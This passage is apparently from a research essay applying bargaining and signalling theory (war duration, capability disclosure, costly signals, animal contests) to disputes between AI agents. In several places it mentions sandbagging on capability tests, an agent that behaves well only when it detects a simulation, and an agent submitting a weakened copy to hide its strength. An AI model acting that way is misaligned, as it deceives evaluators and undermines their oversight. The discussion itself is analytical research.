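In the example with a weak and a strong B, A could also end the dispute at once by offering 0.65, which either type would accept, leaving A with 0.35. Fighting to the end is worth 0.68 to A against weak B and 0.25 against strong B, or 0.465 on average, so A would rather fight. Sjostrom (2023), in a working-paper version of *Long Wars*, calls this the lemons condition, after the used-car market, where a buyer who can't tell good cars from bad ones won't pay the price of a good one.

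In this case, A learns nothing from making extra offers as long as B loses nothing by refusing, because weak B will refuse anything that strong B refuses. A can learn from fighting because weak B can copy strong B's answers but not its chance of surviving. Fearon and Jin compare fighting to haggling over a used car while driving it across the country.

In their numerical examples, making offers more often shortens the war only a little in this case. They add a small difference in strength to the dispute over resolve, so that B would win 51 per cent of decisive outcomes if strong and 49 per cent if weak. With monthly offers, the average war more than doubles in length, to 4.4 months. Daily offers shorten it only to about three months. In another example, B is an insurgency that can never take over the country. A weak insurgency would hold out for a year on average, while a strong one would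 never lose. Moving from monthly to weekly offers shortens the average war from 1.23 years to 1.02.

The result doesn't depend on the details of Powell's procedure. In *Long Wars*, Baliga and Sjostrom (2026) use the same approach as Fey and Ramsay to derive a minimum expected length for such a war. A strong side insists on a large share, and its opponent concedes it only after a long enough fight.

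Uncertainty about capability doesn't always prolong conflict. In the previous section's example, A's chance of winning was 0.6 against a strong B and 0.68 against a weak one. Fighting the weak B was worth 0.58 to A, while the terms that satisfied the strong B left A with 0.62. A gains by offering those terms to both types, so rapid offers would bring a quick settlement, as with hidden resolve. In the new example, A would also rather concede 0.65 than fight to the finish if it thought the chance that B was weak was below about 23 per cent. Capability uncertainty causes long conflicts when A would do better to fight a weak opponent than to give it a strong one's terms, and A thinks its opponent is fairly likely to be weak.

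### What battles and offers teach

*The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations* (Slantchev, 2003) models war as a series of battles over a fixed number of objectives, with both sides able to make offers. A side that captures all the objectives wins. One side knows the probability of winning each battle, and the other knows only that its opponent is weak, moderately strong or very strong.

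Battle results are noisy, but neither side can fake them. A weak side might win a battle by luck, so no run of results rules out a type completely, though in the long run the results will expose a weak side that poses as a strong one. Bargaining behavior can separate the types exactly, but each side chooses how to bargain by considering what the opponent will conclude from it.

When both sides are patient enough, the war in Slantchev's model lasts at most two battles. The uninformed side opens with an offer that only a weak opponent accepts. After the first battle, a moderately strong opponent makes an acceptable counteroffer, while a very strong one demands terms it knows the other side will refuse. That demand signals strength because it commits the opponent to another battle. The uninformed side then offers terms that even a very strong opponent accepts.

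The two sources can also conflict, since an opponent looks strong when it refuses an offer but weaker if it then loses a battle. A very strong side may therefore refuse to settle just after a defeat, when the terms would be poor, although it would have settled after a victory. Slantchev concludes that the sides stop fighting once they roughly agree on how likely each outcome is, which can happen long before either expects to lose. If its opponent overrates it, a weak side can even gain from a short war that it would lose if the fighting continued.

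In this model, the uninformed side learns more from offers and refusals than from battles. But Slantchev acknowledges that learning is faster because he requires a side that rejects an offer to make a counteroffer. He also assumes that the sides keep any agreement they reach. Fearon and Jin cite contrasting evidence from real wars. Reiter's study of 22 key decisions about ending six major interstate wars found that leaders often kept their demands the same, or even raised them, after serious defeats.

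### When A cannot promise restraint

Fearon and Jin explain this stubbornness by dropping the assumption that A keeps its word. In the example, A would do better by fighting weak B than by honoring the later offers. If weak B accepts 0.47, it reveals that it is weak, and A keeps only 0.53 when fighting would bring 0.68. With no court to enforce the deal, A will go back on it. An earlier draft by Fearon, *Fighting rather than Bargaining* (2007), identified this problem. Economists call it the ratchet effect, in which an agent that accepts poor terms shows that it would accept worse ones.

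Suppose A can reopen the terms as soon as B reveals it is weak, and push B down to 0.28. Weak B then gains nothing by accepting early. If it refuses, it gets what fighting is worth plus a small chance of lasting until A offers 0.65. Both types therefore refuse every low offer, and A can learn only from whether B survives. The table shows how A's beliefs change and compares A's payoff from conceding 0.65 now with its payoff from fighting one more round first.

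| Rounds B has survived | Chance that B is weak | A's payoff from conceding now | A's payoff from one more round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 38% | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 28% | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 20% | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 13% | 0.35 | 0.354 |
| 5 | 9% | 0.35 | 0.346 |

A concedes after five rounds, and no offer it makes before then has any chance of being accepted. A strong B reaches that point without a decisive result 33 per cent of the time and a weak B only 3 per cent, so more than four in five of these conflicts end in outright victory for one side. With binding offers, the war would have lasted at most four rounds, and a weak B would often have settled earlier. If a weak B could be sure of keeping a somewhat better deal after revealing itself, a few early offers might succeed, but Fearon and Jin find that the same long stretch of pure fighting follows if those offers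 fail.

Hidden resolve doesn't lead to this standoff. A soft B is just as afraid of revealing itself, so it refuses any offer that a tough B would refuse. But A is better off giving both types the tough B's terms than fighting either, so it offers those terms immediately. Since both types accept, acceptance reveals nothing that A could exploit later. A loses some bargaining power because it can't promise restraint, but this doesn't cause a war.

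Debs (2024), in *Assurance and Self-Assurance under Power Imbalance*, disputes how general this is. In his model, the two sides divide a new prize in each of two periods, and A can't promise to repeat a generous offer in the second. He finds that A's inability to commit causes no additional conflict under either kind of uncertainty. B expects A to demand more later and asks for compensation now, so the total value of the deal to each side stays the same.

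The two results rest on different assumptions about what A can take back. In Debs's model, A must deliver the current period's share once B accepts it, so A can compensate B in advance for revealing its type, whereas in Fearon and Jin's model A can cancel even the deal that B has just accepted. Debs's model also has only two rounds of offers, while Fearon and Jin's strongest results concern offers made in very quick succession. Debs does find another way in which hidden capability makes war more likely when there is a future to bargain over. A decisive victory now would spare A later concessions, which makes a risky demand more attractive.

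### Agents that bargain in milliseconds

These models describe governments, rebels and firms, so applying them to software agents is an inference. Suppose two agents can exchange thousands of offers before either could do the other much harm. If they are unsure only of each other's resolve, the theory implies they should settle almost immediately, on terms close to what the toughest plausible opponent would accept. If they are unsure of each other's capability and the lemons condition holds, faster communication won't prevent a fight. To avoid one, they would need other evidence of strength, perhaps from a staged test.

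Patience would not help AI agents avoid a long war. In one of Fearon and Jin's examples of hidden capability, making both sides more patient by cutting their annual discount rate from 5 to 1 per cent lengthens the longest possible war from 5.8 years to 7.7.

Current language models don't bargain as efficiently as the theory assumes. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, a buyer who knew the state of demand bargained with a seller who did not. Across 9,840 negotiations, the models reached agreement 98.9 per cent of the time but took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the theoretical equilibrium. The most capable models took more rounds than the weakest. A few extra rounds hardly matter if each takes milliseconds. But here too, neither side could fight.

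The prediction about resolve could also fail because A has a reason to avoid rapid bargaining. In the earlier example, A gets 0.65 on average from a single final offer but only about 0.62 from rapid offers, so it would gain by committing to make only one. A government would find it hard to make that commitment convincing, but a software agent might manage it by showing its opponent the code it runs. Fearon and Jin point out that some models of strikes explain long delays by assuming this kind of commitment, where one side can refuse to make or answer offers for a set time.

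Reputation is another obstacle, because an agent that will face many opponents may refuse a good offer to avoid looking soft to the others. This could matter more for AI systems than for states, since thousands of copies of one model might bargain in the same way, and a concession by one copy would be evidence about all of them. The political scientist Todd Sechser has argued that weak states fight strong ones for a similar reason, to avoid inviting further demands. Debs objects that Sechser's result depends on the weak state thinking future disputes more likely than the strong state does. Some designers might also have programmed their agents to refuse. If A thinks B may be one of these agents, A can't be certain that any offer it is willing to make will end the dispute.

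Agreements that agents can cancel would be most harmful where capability is uncertain, because a weak agent would have no safe way to settle early. Debs's model suggests that paying the weak agent at once, in a form the other side can't take back, would partly solve this. Outside enforcement of the deal would also help, and Fearon and Jin recommend it for wars that the ratchet effect prolongs.

Finally, AI agents may fight as fast as they bargain. The outcome in these models depends on how many offers the agents can exchange before the fighting decides the matter, so a cyberattack that succeeds in milliseconds would cancel the advantage of bargaining in milliseconds. In Fearon and Jin's example of hidden resolve, where a war would last a year if nobody negotiated, 1 per cent of wars end in military victory when A makes daily offers, 4 per cent when it makes weekly offers and 16 per cent when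 it makes monthly ones. A fast contest would still reveal capability quickly if strong agents visibly outlasted weak ones, but some attacks may reveal nothing until they succeed. When Fearon and Jin assume that survival carries no information, and that B would win three quarters of decisive outcomes if strong and one quarter if weak, only 3 per cent of wars end in a negotiated deal.

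## Can an agent prove its capability by demonstrating it?

An agent whose opponent underrates it can try to show its strength before fighting starts. If its disclosures are verifiable, it can stay silent or reveal only part of what it knows, but it cannot lie, so Fey and Ramsay's limit on peace when capability is hidden no longer applies.

### Why silence gives weak agents away

Suppose B's chance of winning is 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, each equally likely, and only B knows which. Fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.05. If the agents settle, B's share equals A's estimate of B's chance of winning. If no type of B discloses anything, that estimate is 0.5. The strongest B would rather fight, for an expected payoff of 0.65, than accept 0.5, but it does better still by proving its strength and receiving 0.7.

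A silent B must then be one of the two weaker types, whose average chance is 0.4. If B's chance is 0.5, it would rather prove that and receive 0.5. Only the weakest type is left, so its silence identifies it as surely as a test would. Every type settles at its true chance, so nobody fights. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published versions of this unraveling argument separately in 1981.

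B only has to prove that it is at least as strong as it claims. If B shows that it would win at least half the time, A will conclude that B's chance of winning is exactly 0.5, because a stronger B would have shown more. This helps AI agents, since a test can rarely establish more than a minimum level of capability.

### When strong agents stay silent

*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) reviews several reasons why unraveling can fail. The simplest is that a demonstration may use more resources than it is worth. In the example, the strongest B gains 0.05 by proving its strength instead of fighting, so it won't use resources worth more than that on a demonstration. It will also stay silent if the demonstration would reveal a secret worth more than 0.05 to it.

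An agent may also gain nothing by proving its strength. Suppose A makes a single final offer. If B proves its strength, A offers only what conflict is worth to B, which is 0.65 for the strongest type and 0.45 for the middle one. If B stays silent, A's best offer is 0.25, which those two types reject because they can get the same 0.65 and 0.45 by fighting. Neither gains by disclosing, so every type may stay silent, and conflict then breaks out two times in three. The loss falls on A, which averages 0.48 instead of the 0.55 it would get if B always disclosed. A could solve the problem by promising a slightly better deal to any B that proves its strength, if B had reason to trust the promise.

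*From Design to Disclosure* (2024) analyzes a broad class of games in which the informed side does not gain from being fully known. In these games, unraveling is only one of many possible results, and in some equilibria the informed side does worse than if it had no evidence to show.

An agent may also be unsure how its audience will react to proof of its strength, which might lead one opponent to make concessions and provoke another into attacking first. *Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes companies that are similarly unsure of their audience's reaction.

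*Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, a longer version of DiGiovanni and Clifton's paper, cites a general result that unraveling is certain if no chain of types, each wanting to pass for the next, leads back to its start. In the example, every type wants to look stronger, so the chain ends at the strongest. If the strongest type wanted to look weak, as Japan had reason to do before it attacked Russia in 1904, the chain would lead back to its start and the result would no longer guarantee unraveling.

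### An agent that might not know its own strength

In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts, whose release would change the firm's share price but not its earnings. In his model, investors can't tell whether a silent manager has bad news or no news.

The same reasoning applies to capability. Suppose B's chance of winning is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1, and there is a one-half chance that B has learned the true value. B can prove its strength if it has learned the value, but it can't prove that it hasn't learned it. B's share again equals A's estimate.

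Let t be the strength below which an informed B stays silent. A silent B is then one of two kinds:

- an uninformed B, which has probability 1/2 and an average strength of 1/2;
- an informed B weaker than t, which has probability t/2 and an average strength of t/2.

A's estimate of a silent B's strength is therefore

(1/2 × 1/2 + t/2 × t/2) / (1/2 + t/2) = (1 + t²) / (2(1 + t)).

An informed B with strength t must do equally well by proving its strength or staying silent. The estimate must therefore equal t, which gives t² + 2t − 1 = 0, so t is √2 − 1, or about 0.41. Every informed B below that level stays silent and receives 0.41, even one with no chance of winning.

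This hurts the uninformed B, because A offers it only 0.41 even though it would win half the time on average. If the damage to B from conflict is less than about 0.09, it will refuse the offer and fight. Weak agents that stay silent to hide their weakness can thus cause a conflict with an agent that has nothing to hide.

The threshold falls as A becomes surer that B knows its own strength. It is 0.24 if B is informed with probability 0.9, and 0.09 if that probability is 0.99. For an AI agent, ignorance of its own strength is often a plausible excuse, because nobody may have tested it in the contest in question. The excuse is less plausible if the agent's developer is known to test everything.

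### Tests, simulated contests and lotteries

The cheapest demonstration is a public test with fixed tasks, though Goldstein's point about converting exam scores into odds of victory applies here.

A simulated contest comes closer to proof. The two agents, or copies of them, fight repeatedly in a test environment and count the wins. If a real conflict would lose each side 5 per cent of the value in dispute, the bargaining range is 10 percentage points wide, and neither agent would do better by fighting than by accepting a division at the estimated odds, as long as the estimate is within 5 points of the truth. About 400 independent contests give that precision at least 95 per cent of the time. Software agents might be able to rehearse a cyberattack that many times in a day, which armies can't do with a war.

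Random error in a simulation does little harm if both agents rely on the same results, because shared ignorance doesn't prevent a deal. An error is more dangerous if one agent knows the estimate is wrong. For example, an agent might hold back its best methods in the simulation, accept somewhat worse terms on paper, and then fight for better ones.

If the agents can't divide the prize, they can hold a lottery weighted by each agent's true odds of winning a conflict. If A's chance of winning, p, is 0.6 and fighting would lose each agent 0.1, the lottery is worth 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B before the draw, while conflict is worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B. A single run of a trusted simulator, as in the example from Clifton's research agenda, would serve as the draw.

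If B loses the lottery, it gets nothing, while conflict would still be worth 0.3 to it, so it has a reason to fight anyway. A lottery therefore needs some way to hold the loser to the result. Dividing the stakes in proportion to the lottery's odds would give B 0.4, which is more than conflict is worth to it, so B would have no reason to break the agreement.

### Disclosure on conditions

Conditional disclosure is meant for agents that can prove their strength only by exposing a secret. In DiGiovanni and Clifton's example, country 2 has either a weak or a strong army. Country 2 also has a weak point in one of two places, and inspectors assessing the army would find it. Country 1 makes a single offer, and it can also launch a sneak attack on either place. It would benefit from attacking the right place but would lose more by attacking the wrong one, so it won't attack without information about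 where the weak point is.

Suppose country 2 would win a war with probability 0.7 if strong and 0.3 if weak, and war reduces each side's payoff by 0.05. As long as country 1 thinks the chance that country 2 is strong is below 80 per cent, it offers 0.25, and a strong country 2 fights, with an expected payoff of 0.65. If a strong country 2 admitted the inspectors, country 1 would raise its offer to 0.65 and then attack the weak point. Country 2 would end up with less than it expects from war, so it keeps the inspectors out.

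With conditional disclosure, country 2 admits the inspectors only if country 1 has already bound itself not to exploit the weak point and to offer a share equal to country 2's true chance of winning. A strong country 2 then gets 0.7 instead of 0.65, and country 1 keeps 0.3 instead of the 0.25 it would expect from fighting a strong army.

In the general version, each agent hands its decisions to a device, such as a computer program, that can read the other agents' devices. If all the devices match, each discloses its owner's private information and carries out the agreed actions. If one agent submits a different device, the other devices withhold their owners' information from that agent and punish it. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such agents can reach in equilibrium any feasible outcome that gives each agent, on average, at least as much as it could get under that punishment. Some of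 these outcomes are efficient, meaning that no agent could gain without another losing.

This removes the obstacle that Fey and Ramsay identified, because an agent's terms now depend on what it has disclosed. In the earlier dispute where A's chance lay between 0.3 and 0.7, the agents can always settle at the true odds.

By the theorem, a peaceful equilibrium exists, but the agents won't necessarily choose it. Wasteful equilibria can exist too, and the agents may disagree about which efficient outcome is fair.

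Devices that require an exact match are also fragile, because two programs that behave identically but differ by a line of code would punish each other. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore designed a program that simulates its counterparts and cooperates if they would cooperate with it. Two such programs could simulate each other forever, so each cooperates unconditionally with a small probability. A cheat can exploit this, but if the probability is 1 per cent, cheating gains at most about 2 per cent of the largest payoff in the game.

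The simulated programs must not be able to tell whether they are in a simulation, because a program that could tell would cooperate when simulated and cheat when the outcome counted.

These results assume that agents know their own types, share a common prior, can make binding commitments and trust a common source of random numbers. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that neither human institutions nor current AI systems are transparent enough, or good enough at making commitments, to meet these requirements. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) raises the related objections that revealing a model's source code may be impractical and that separately built commitments may not work together.

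### Is the copy the real agent?

In the model, disclosure is truthful by assumption. In practice, B would hand over some code, and A would have to check that this code governs B's behavior. DiGiovanni and Clifton name this as an obstacle and add that A may be able to read B's private information directly from the code before A has disclosed anything.

They suggest two ways to protect the secrets. B could be built in modules, so it could show the code for its strategy without the code for its private information. Or both agents could place copies of themselves in a secure box. The copies would read each other's full code and report only what each agent's device was set to disclose. If a copy tried to send out anything else, the box would delete its contents.

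Neither method proves that the tested copy is the agent that would fight. A strong agent could hide its strength by submitting a weakened copy. Faking strength would be harder, because a weak agent would first have to get hold of a stronger system. If it could borrow one for the test, it might also be able to borrow it for the conflict, though perhaps not for long.

Even a genuine copy leaves out much of what decides a contest. Code doesn't show how much computing power an agent controls or how many copies it can run. For capability, a live performance on the agent's own hardware may therefore be better evidence than an inspection. (Inspection has more to offer as evidence of an agent's values, which no performance can settle.)

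### Why a test result is only a minimum

An agent that succeeds at a task without luck or outside help has shown that it can do the task. Failure is ambiguous. The agent may lack the ability or have failed on purpose, or the testers may have given it a poor prompt, the wrong tools or too little time.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), measured how much the time allowance matters. They collected results for up to 12 language models, released between April 2025 and April 2026, on seven benchmarks. Testers usually limit how many tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) a model may use on a task. For the five main benchmarks, the researchers allowed 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt, ten to a thousand times the usual limits. They also let each model summarize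 its earlier work when it ran short of memory, and submit up to 999 answers.

On some of the benchmarks, including FrontierMath and a test of work in a computer terminal, scores kept rising as budgets grew well past the usual limits. At large budgets, newer models generally scored higher, solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably. McFadyen and colleagues deliberately kept their methods simple, so even these scores are minimums.

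The effect is large for hacking, which is probably the closest of these skills to a real contest between AI agents. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures cyber tasks by how long they would take a skilled human. With 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models could complete tasks of about 2 hours with 80 per cent reliability. With 50 million tokens, that rose to about 14 hours. In a simulated attack on a computer network that would take an expert about 20 hours, no model finished with fewer than 30 million tokens. A tester who stopped at 10 million would have concluded that no model could complete the attack.

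An agent's capability also depends on its scaffold, the software that gives the model instructions and tools and manages its work. *ReCreate* (2026) compares several human-designed scaffolds for the same model on a set of software problems. The model solved 184 of the problems with at least one scaffold. With the best single scaffold it solved only 147 of these, and with each of the others it missed between 65 and 82. An opponent that had seen the model work with only one scaffold would have underrated it.

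A can't correct for this by adding a fixed margin to B's score, because the margin varies by task. On a set of medical questions, AISI found that every model stopped improving within its usual budget. Extra compute helped most on tasks where a model could check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit.

A test can also be easier than the conflict. In the cyber tasks, the testers told the models when an attempt had succeeded, which a real target might not do. One success in five attempts shows that an agent can do a task, but not that it can do it reliably. So a test result shows the agent's minimum capability only for conflicts in which it has at least as much help as it had in the test.

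Deliberate failure, which AI researchers call sandbagging, is harder to rule out. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes how a developer might estimate an upper limit on what a model can do. The developer builds and tests a substitute meant to be at least as dangerous as the model, rather than trusting the model's own performance. This requires more access to the model than an opponent in a dispute is likely to get.

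Unraveling can still occur when tests show only a minimum strength, as long as each type can show its full strength. It fails if the test can't show that much. Suppose B would win with probability 0.7, but the test shows only that this probability is at least 0.5. A reasons that a stronger B would have shown more, and offers 0.5. B refuses because conflict is worth 0.65 to it, and they fight even though B tried to prove everything it could.

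Testing at several budgets would help, because a score that stops rising as the budget grows is better evidence of an agent's limit than a single result. But AISI notes that estimating a model's limit reliably takes many tasks and repeated attempts, which makes it expensive. The right budget also depends on how much the agent would spend in a real conflict. That depends partly on its resolve, so an agent willing to spend more can also be more capable.

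Success can prove that an agent is strong, but an agent that wants to reassure its opponent has the harder task of proving that it is weak, and it can't do this by failing. If A fears that B is hiding its strength, poor test results won't reassure A, because B could have failed on purpose.

### Cannons after Constantinople

Some historical evidence suggests that public demonstrations of strength reduce fighting. Tchaouchev (2025), in *Learning When to Fight: Technological Diffusion and Frequency of Conflict in Medieval Europe*, argues that a new weapon makes war more likely while opponents disagree about what it can do, and less likely once they have seen it used.

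By the 1440s, European gunsmiths could make cannons that broke castle walls, but many commanders still doubted their value. Christine de Pizan had written in a treatise that taking a well-defended castle or city required 248 cannons, about as many as the kingdom of France had in the 1450s. In 1453 the Ottomans used up to 70 cannons to capture Constantinople, whose land walls no besieging army had breached in a thousand years. The Ottomans had no better guns than western Europeans did, but they fired them in groups at a single point and kept firing so the defenders couldn't make repairs.

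Detailed news traveled slowly, and the first Greek refugees didn't reach England until 1455. Tchaouchev used this delay as a natural experiment. He recorded 357 sieges in western and central Europe between 1443 and 1463, and compared dioceses that were cheap to reach from Constantinople with those that were expensive, before and after the city fell.

Sieges became less common in places that would have heard the news from Constantinople sooner. In the five years after 1453, a diocese one standard deviation closer to the city had about 0.9 fewer sieges than it otherwise would have had, a fall of 94 per cent. The effect faded after 1458, which is what we would expect if the news had reached everyone by then. Attackers also began to use cannons to persuade defenders to surrender. At Bamburgh Castle in 1464, the besiegers lined up their guns in view of the garrison before opening fire, and the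 defenders surrendered after the first volley.

Although the estimate is large, it is significant only at the 10 per cent level with ten years of data on either side of 1453 and the full set of controls. Nearer and farther dioceses may also have been on different trends before the city fell, although a year-by-year test mostly showed no difference between them. Tchaouchev checked two other explanations, a truce among states threatened by the Ottomans and the end of the Hundred Years' War, and neither accounted for the result.

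The study also can't isolate the effect of shared beliefs. Cannons gave attackers so large an advantage that a garrison's secrets, such as the size of its food supply, mattered less. Defenders may have surrendered because the odds had become lopsided, not only because both sides now agreed on them.

The siege of Constantinople showed what cannons could do, and disputants who had taken no part in it learned from it. AI agents built on similar models might also learn about their own disputes from a contest between two others. But Tchaouchev found no decline in the number of wars near Constantinople, only in the number of sieges. He suggests that defenders who expected to lose behind their walls fought in the field instead, where cannons were still slow, inaccurate and hard to move.

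## Why is willingness to fight harder to prove, and what can show it?

An agent can prove its capability by passing a test that a weaker agent would fail. Willingness to fight is harder to prove because an agent that would give way at the first loss can make the same threats as one that would fight to the end. The besiegers at Bamburgh Castle, for example, needed only one volley to show what their guns could do, but they had no equally quick way to show that they would stay through the winter if the walls held.

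A few hundred simulated contests can show two agents their odds of winning, but not how willing each is to fight, because neither has anything to lose in a simulation. An agent that never gives up there may still give up when the losses are real.

Plain statements don't help prove resolve, since bluffers make them too. Slantchev (2004) concludes in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises and the Price of Peace* that a resolved leader has to find something that only resolved leaders would be willing to say or do.

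### Paying now or paying for retreat

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) analyzes two ways a leader can show willingness to fight. The leader can sink costs by paying for something, such as a troop mobilisation, regardless of what happens next. Or the leader can tie hands by arranging to suffer a loss later only if they don't carry out the threat. In Fearon's example, the leader's own public will punish a retreat.

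To see how sinking costs works, suppose B demands a prize that A holds. The prize is worth 0.9 to a resolved B and 0.3 to an unresolved one. Conflict costs either type 0.2 and gives it an even chance of winning, so the ratio c/v is 0.22 for the resolved B and 0.67 for the unresolved one. Fighting is worth 0.5 × 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.25 to the resolved B and 0.5 × 0.3 − 0.2 = −0.05 to the unresolved B, which would rather go without the prize. A would hand over the prize to avoid a fight, but not to an opponent that wouldn't fight for it.

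If B publicly destroys 0.4 of its own wealth, and A takes this as proof of resolve and concedes, a resolved B ends up with 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, twice what it could expect from fighting. An unresolved B would end up with −0.1, so it doesn't destroy the wealth, and A's inference is correct. Any amount between 0.3 and 0.65 would work. An unresolved B would also be willing to destroy less than 0.3, so A would learn nothing, and a resolved B would do better to fight than to destroy more than 0.65.

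To be believed this way, B gives up 0.4, twice what the conflict itself would have taken from it (0.2). B gains only because it gets the prize for certain instead of half the time.

B could tie its hands instead by leaving a deposit of 0.1 with a third party, who keeps the money if B demands the prize, is refused and then gives way. B gets the money back if A concedes. Once it has left the deposit, an unresolved B would rather fight, which is worth −0.05, than give way and lose 0.1. Both types of B would therefore carry out the threat, although the deposit doesn't reveal which type B is.

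The danger is that A may be resolved too, meaning that it would rather fight than concede. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance of this, and a 50 per cent chance that B is resolved.

| | B destroys 0.4 | B deposits 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average payoff of a resolved B | 0.37 | 0.77 |
| Average payoff of an unresolved B | 0 (it doesn't pay) | 0.23 |
| Chance of conflict | 10% | 20% |

Both types of B do better with the deposit, but conflict is twice as likely, because an unresolved B now fights when it would otherwise have given way. In Fearon's model, too, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war. They also never bluff, meaning that a leader who has paid for a signal or tied their hands always responds to a challenge. Fearon admits that real leaders sometimes do bluff, and treats this as a puzzle for the theory.

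Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, argues that Fearon's list omits two kinds of cost. A cost can fall now or later, and it can be fixed or depend on whether the sender carries out its threat, which makes four combinations. One missing kind is a fixed future cost, such as the upkeep of an American nuclear base abroad, which Quek puts at about $260 million a year for a base in Europe. The other is a cost the sender pays now but can recover by following through.

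In Quek's experiments, all four kinds of signal made a sender more credible when the cost was high, but only the recoverable kind did when the cost was low. The result for sunk costs matches the example, where A learns nothing from a payment below 0.3.

### Mobilising also adds strength

Troop mobilisation is the usual example of a sunk cost, but Slantchev points out that its main purpose is to increase p, the chance of winning. It conveys something about resolve, but it also ties hands, because a stronger army makes fighting more attractive compared with backing down.

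Suppose B loses 0.25 by mobilising but raises its chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.8. As a pure signal, this loss would be too small to prove resolve, because an unresolved B would accept that loss to gain a prize worth 0.3. But once it has mobilised, even an unresolved B can expect 0.8 × 0.3 − 0.2, or 0.04, from fighting, so it will fight if A refuses. A does best to concede to either type, although it still doesn't know which one it faces.

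The published version of *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (Slantchev, 2005) shows that bluffing is possible in equilibrium when one act both sinks costs and ties hands, unlike in models with only one of these signals. The earlier draft also finds that the danger of war need not rise steadily with resolve. A state that values the issue little doesn't mobilise, so there is no war. A state that values it highly mobilises so heavily that its opponent gives up. A state in the middle mobilises enough to make fighting worthwhile but not enough to make the opponent yield, so it attacks.

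Two states can each build up forces because they are unsure of each other, until both prefer fighting to backing down. They then go to war knowing everything they need to know about each other. Slantchev illustrates this with China's entry into the Korean War.

How much a payment shows about resolve depends on its size relative to the sender's wealth. Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary, argued that US nuclear threats were credible because the country had spent $2 billion strengthening its nuclear forces, which would be absurd if it had decided never to use them. Slantchev replies that some countries may be too rich to show resolve just by spending money.

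An AI agent that buys computing power before a dispute is similar to a state that mobilises its army. If the extra computing power helps in the dispute, an opponent that sees the purchase should raise its estimate of the agent's strength. Whether it should also raise its estimate of the agent's resolve depends on how large the price was compared with what the agent could easily afford.

### Threats that cost nothing

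In the autumn of 1876, Russia asked Germany what it would do if Russia went to war with Austria-Hungary. Germany replied privately, and as delicately as it could, that it could not guarantee its neutrality. Germany had moved no troops and made no public promise, but from then on Russia expected it to support Austria.

Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, explains why Russia had good reason to take these words seriously. Germany and Russia both knew that even a veiled threat might push Russia into an alliance with France, Germany's main rival. Germany would have been unwise to risk that unless it cared a good deal about Austria.

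Earlier models left this out because they gave the target of a threat only two options, to give in or stand firm. Trager adds a third, preparing for conflict by arming, finding allies or striking first. A bluffer may then face a stronger opponent that attacks, which is worse than never having made the threat. Trager compares this to applying for a job, where most applicants have reason to exaggerate their experience, but someone who has never flown a plane has good reason not to pose as a pilot, because they would have to fly one if they were believed.

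In Trager's numerical example, the target initially sees a 14 per cent chance that the sender would go to war over the issue. The sender makes a threat only if its own costs of war are fairly low, which happens 46 per cent of the time. A threat raises the target's estimate to 31 per cent, while silence lowers it to zero. The target never gives way without a threat. After a threat, it gives way 66 per cent of the time and otherwise prepares and goes to war.

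More than two thirds of the threats in this example therefore come from senders that would not attack if the target ignored them. The threats are still informative, because the least resolved senders won't accept a one-in-three risk of war to make one.

This works only within limits. Threats become uninformative again, as in the older models, if the target can't usefully prepare. They are also uninformative if the target is so likely to give in that even unresolved senders make them. If the target is very likely to resist, a resolved sender will hide its intentions to catch the target unprepared. Trager calls the wars that follow "diplomatically avoidable", since a threat would have prevented some of them. Trager illustrates this motive with Israel's 1981 attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor. If Israel had issued an ultimatum first, Iraq would most likely have readied its air defenses.

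*How the scope of a demand conveys resolve* (Trager, 2024) describes another way that words alone can convey information, even when the sender alone decides whether to start a conflict. An agent that asks for everything may lose the compromise it could have had. Suppose A will grant half of the prize if B asks for half. If B asks for all of it, A will grant everything 30 per cent of the time and nothing otherwise. If B expects 0.2 from conflict, asking for everything yields an average of 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2, or 0.44, so B asks for half and gets 0.5. If B expects 0.6 from conflict, asking for everything yields an average of 0.72, and B would rather fight than accept half. So if B demands everything, A can be sure that B will fight unless it gets the whole prize.

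Applied to AI agents, both models imply that purely verbal threats are informative only when a bluffer could lose something in the exchange. Two trading programs that can only accept or refuse a fixed deal would have no reason to believe each other's threats. Threats might be more informative between agents that can also cut off access, move their assets or find allies.

### What animals learn about their rivals

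Biologists have applied game theory to animal contests since the 1970s, and they soon found the same difference between strength and resolve. Some displays, such as the roaring of red deer stags, reliably show an animal's size or strength because weak animals would find them too taxing or impossible to produce. Leimar and McNamara (2023), in *Game theory in biology*, call this idea well established but report less agreement about displays of motivation, such as how much an animal values winning. The original argument was that evolution could not sustain such signals because a less motivated animal could fake them.

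The biologist Enquist gave an answer similar to Trager's, that a bluffer risks an attack from a highly motivated opponent. *The Human Anger Face Likely Carries a Dual-Signaling Function* describes a version in which any animal can make a strong or a weak threat, and neither takes effort or resources to produce. A strong animal makes the strong threat and attacks if its opponent also makes it, so a weak animal that bluffs may end up in a fight it can't win.

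Observations of birds partly support this account, since more motivated individuals tend to use higher-level threats. But Leimar and McNamara note that the models don't match much of what animals do. For example, the models don't explain why one species needs several threat displays, or why attacks sometimes come before threats.

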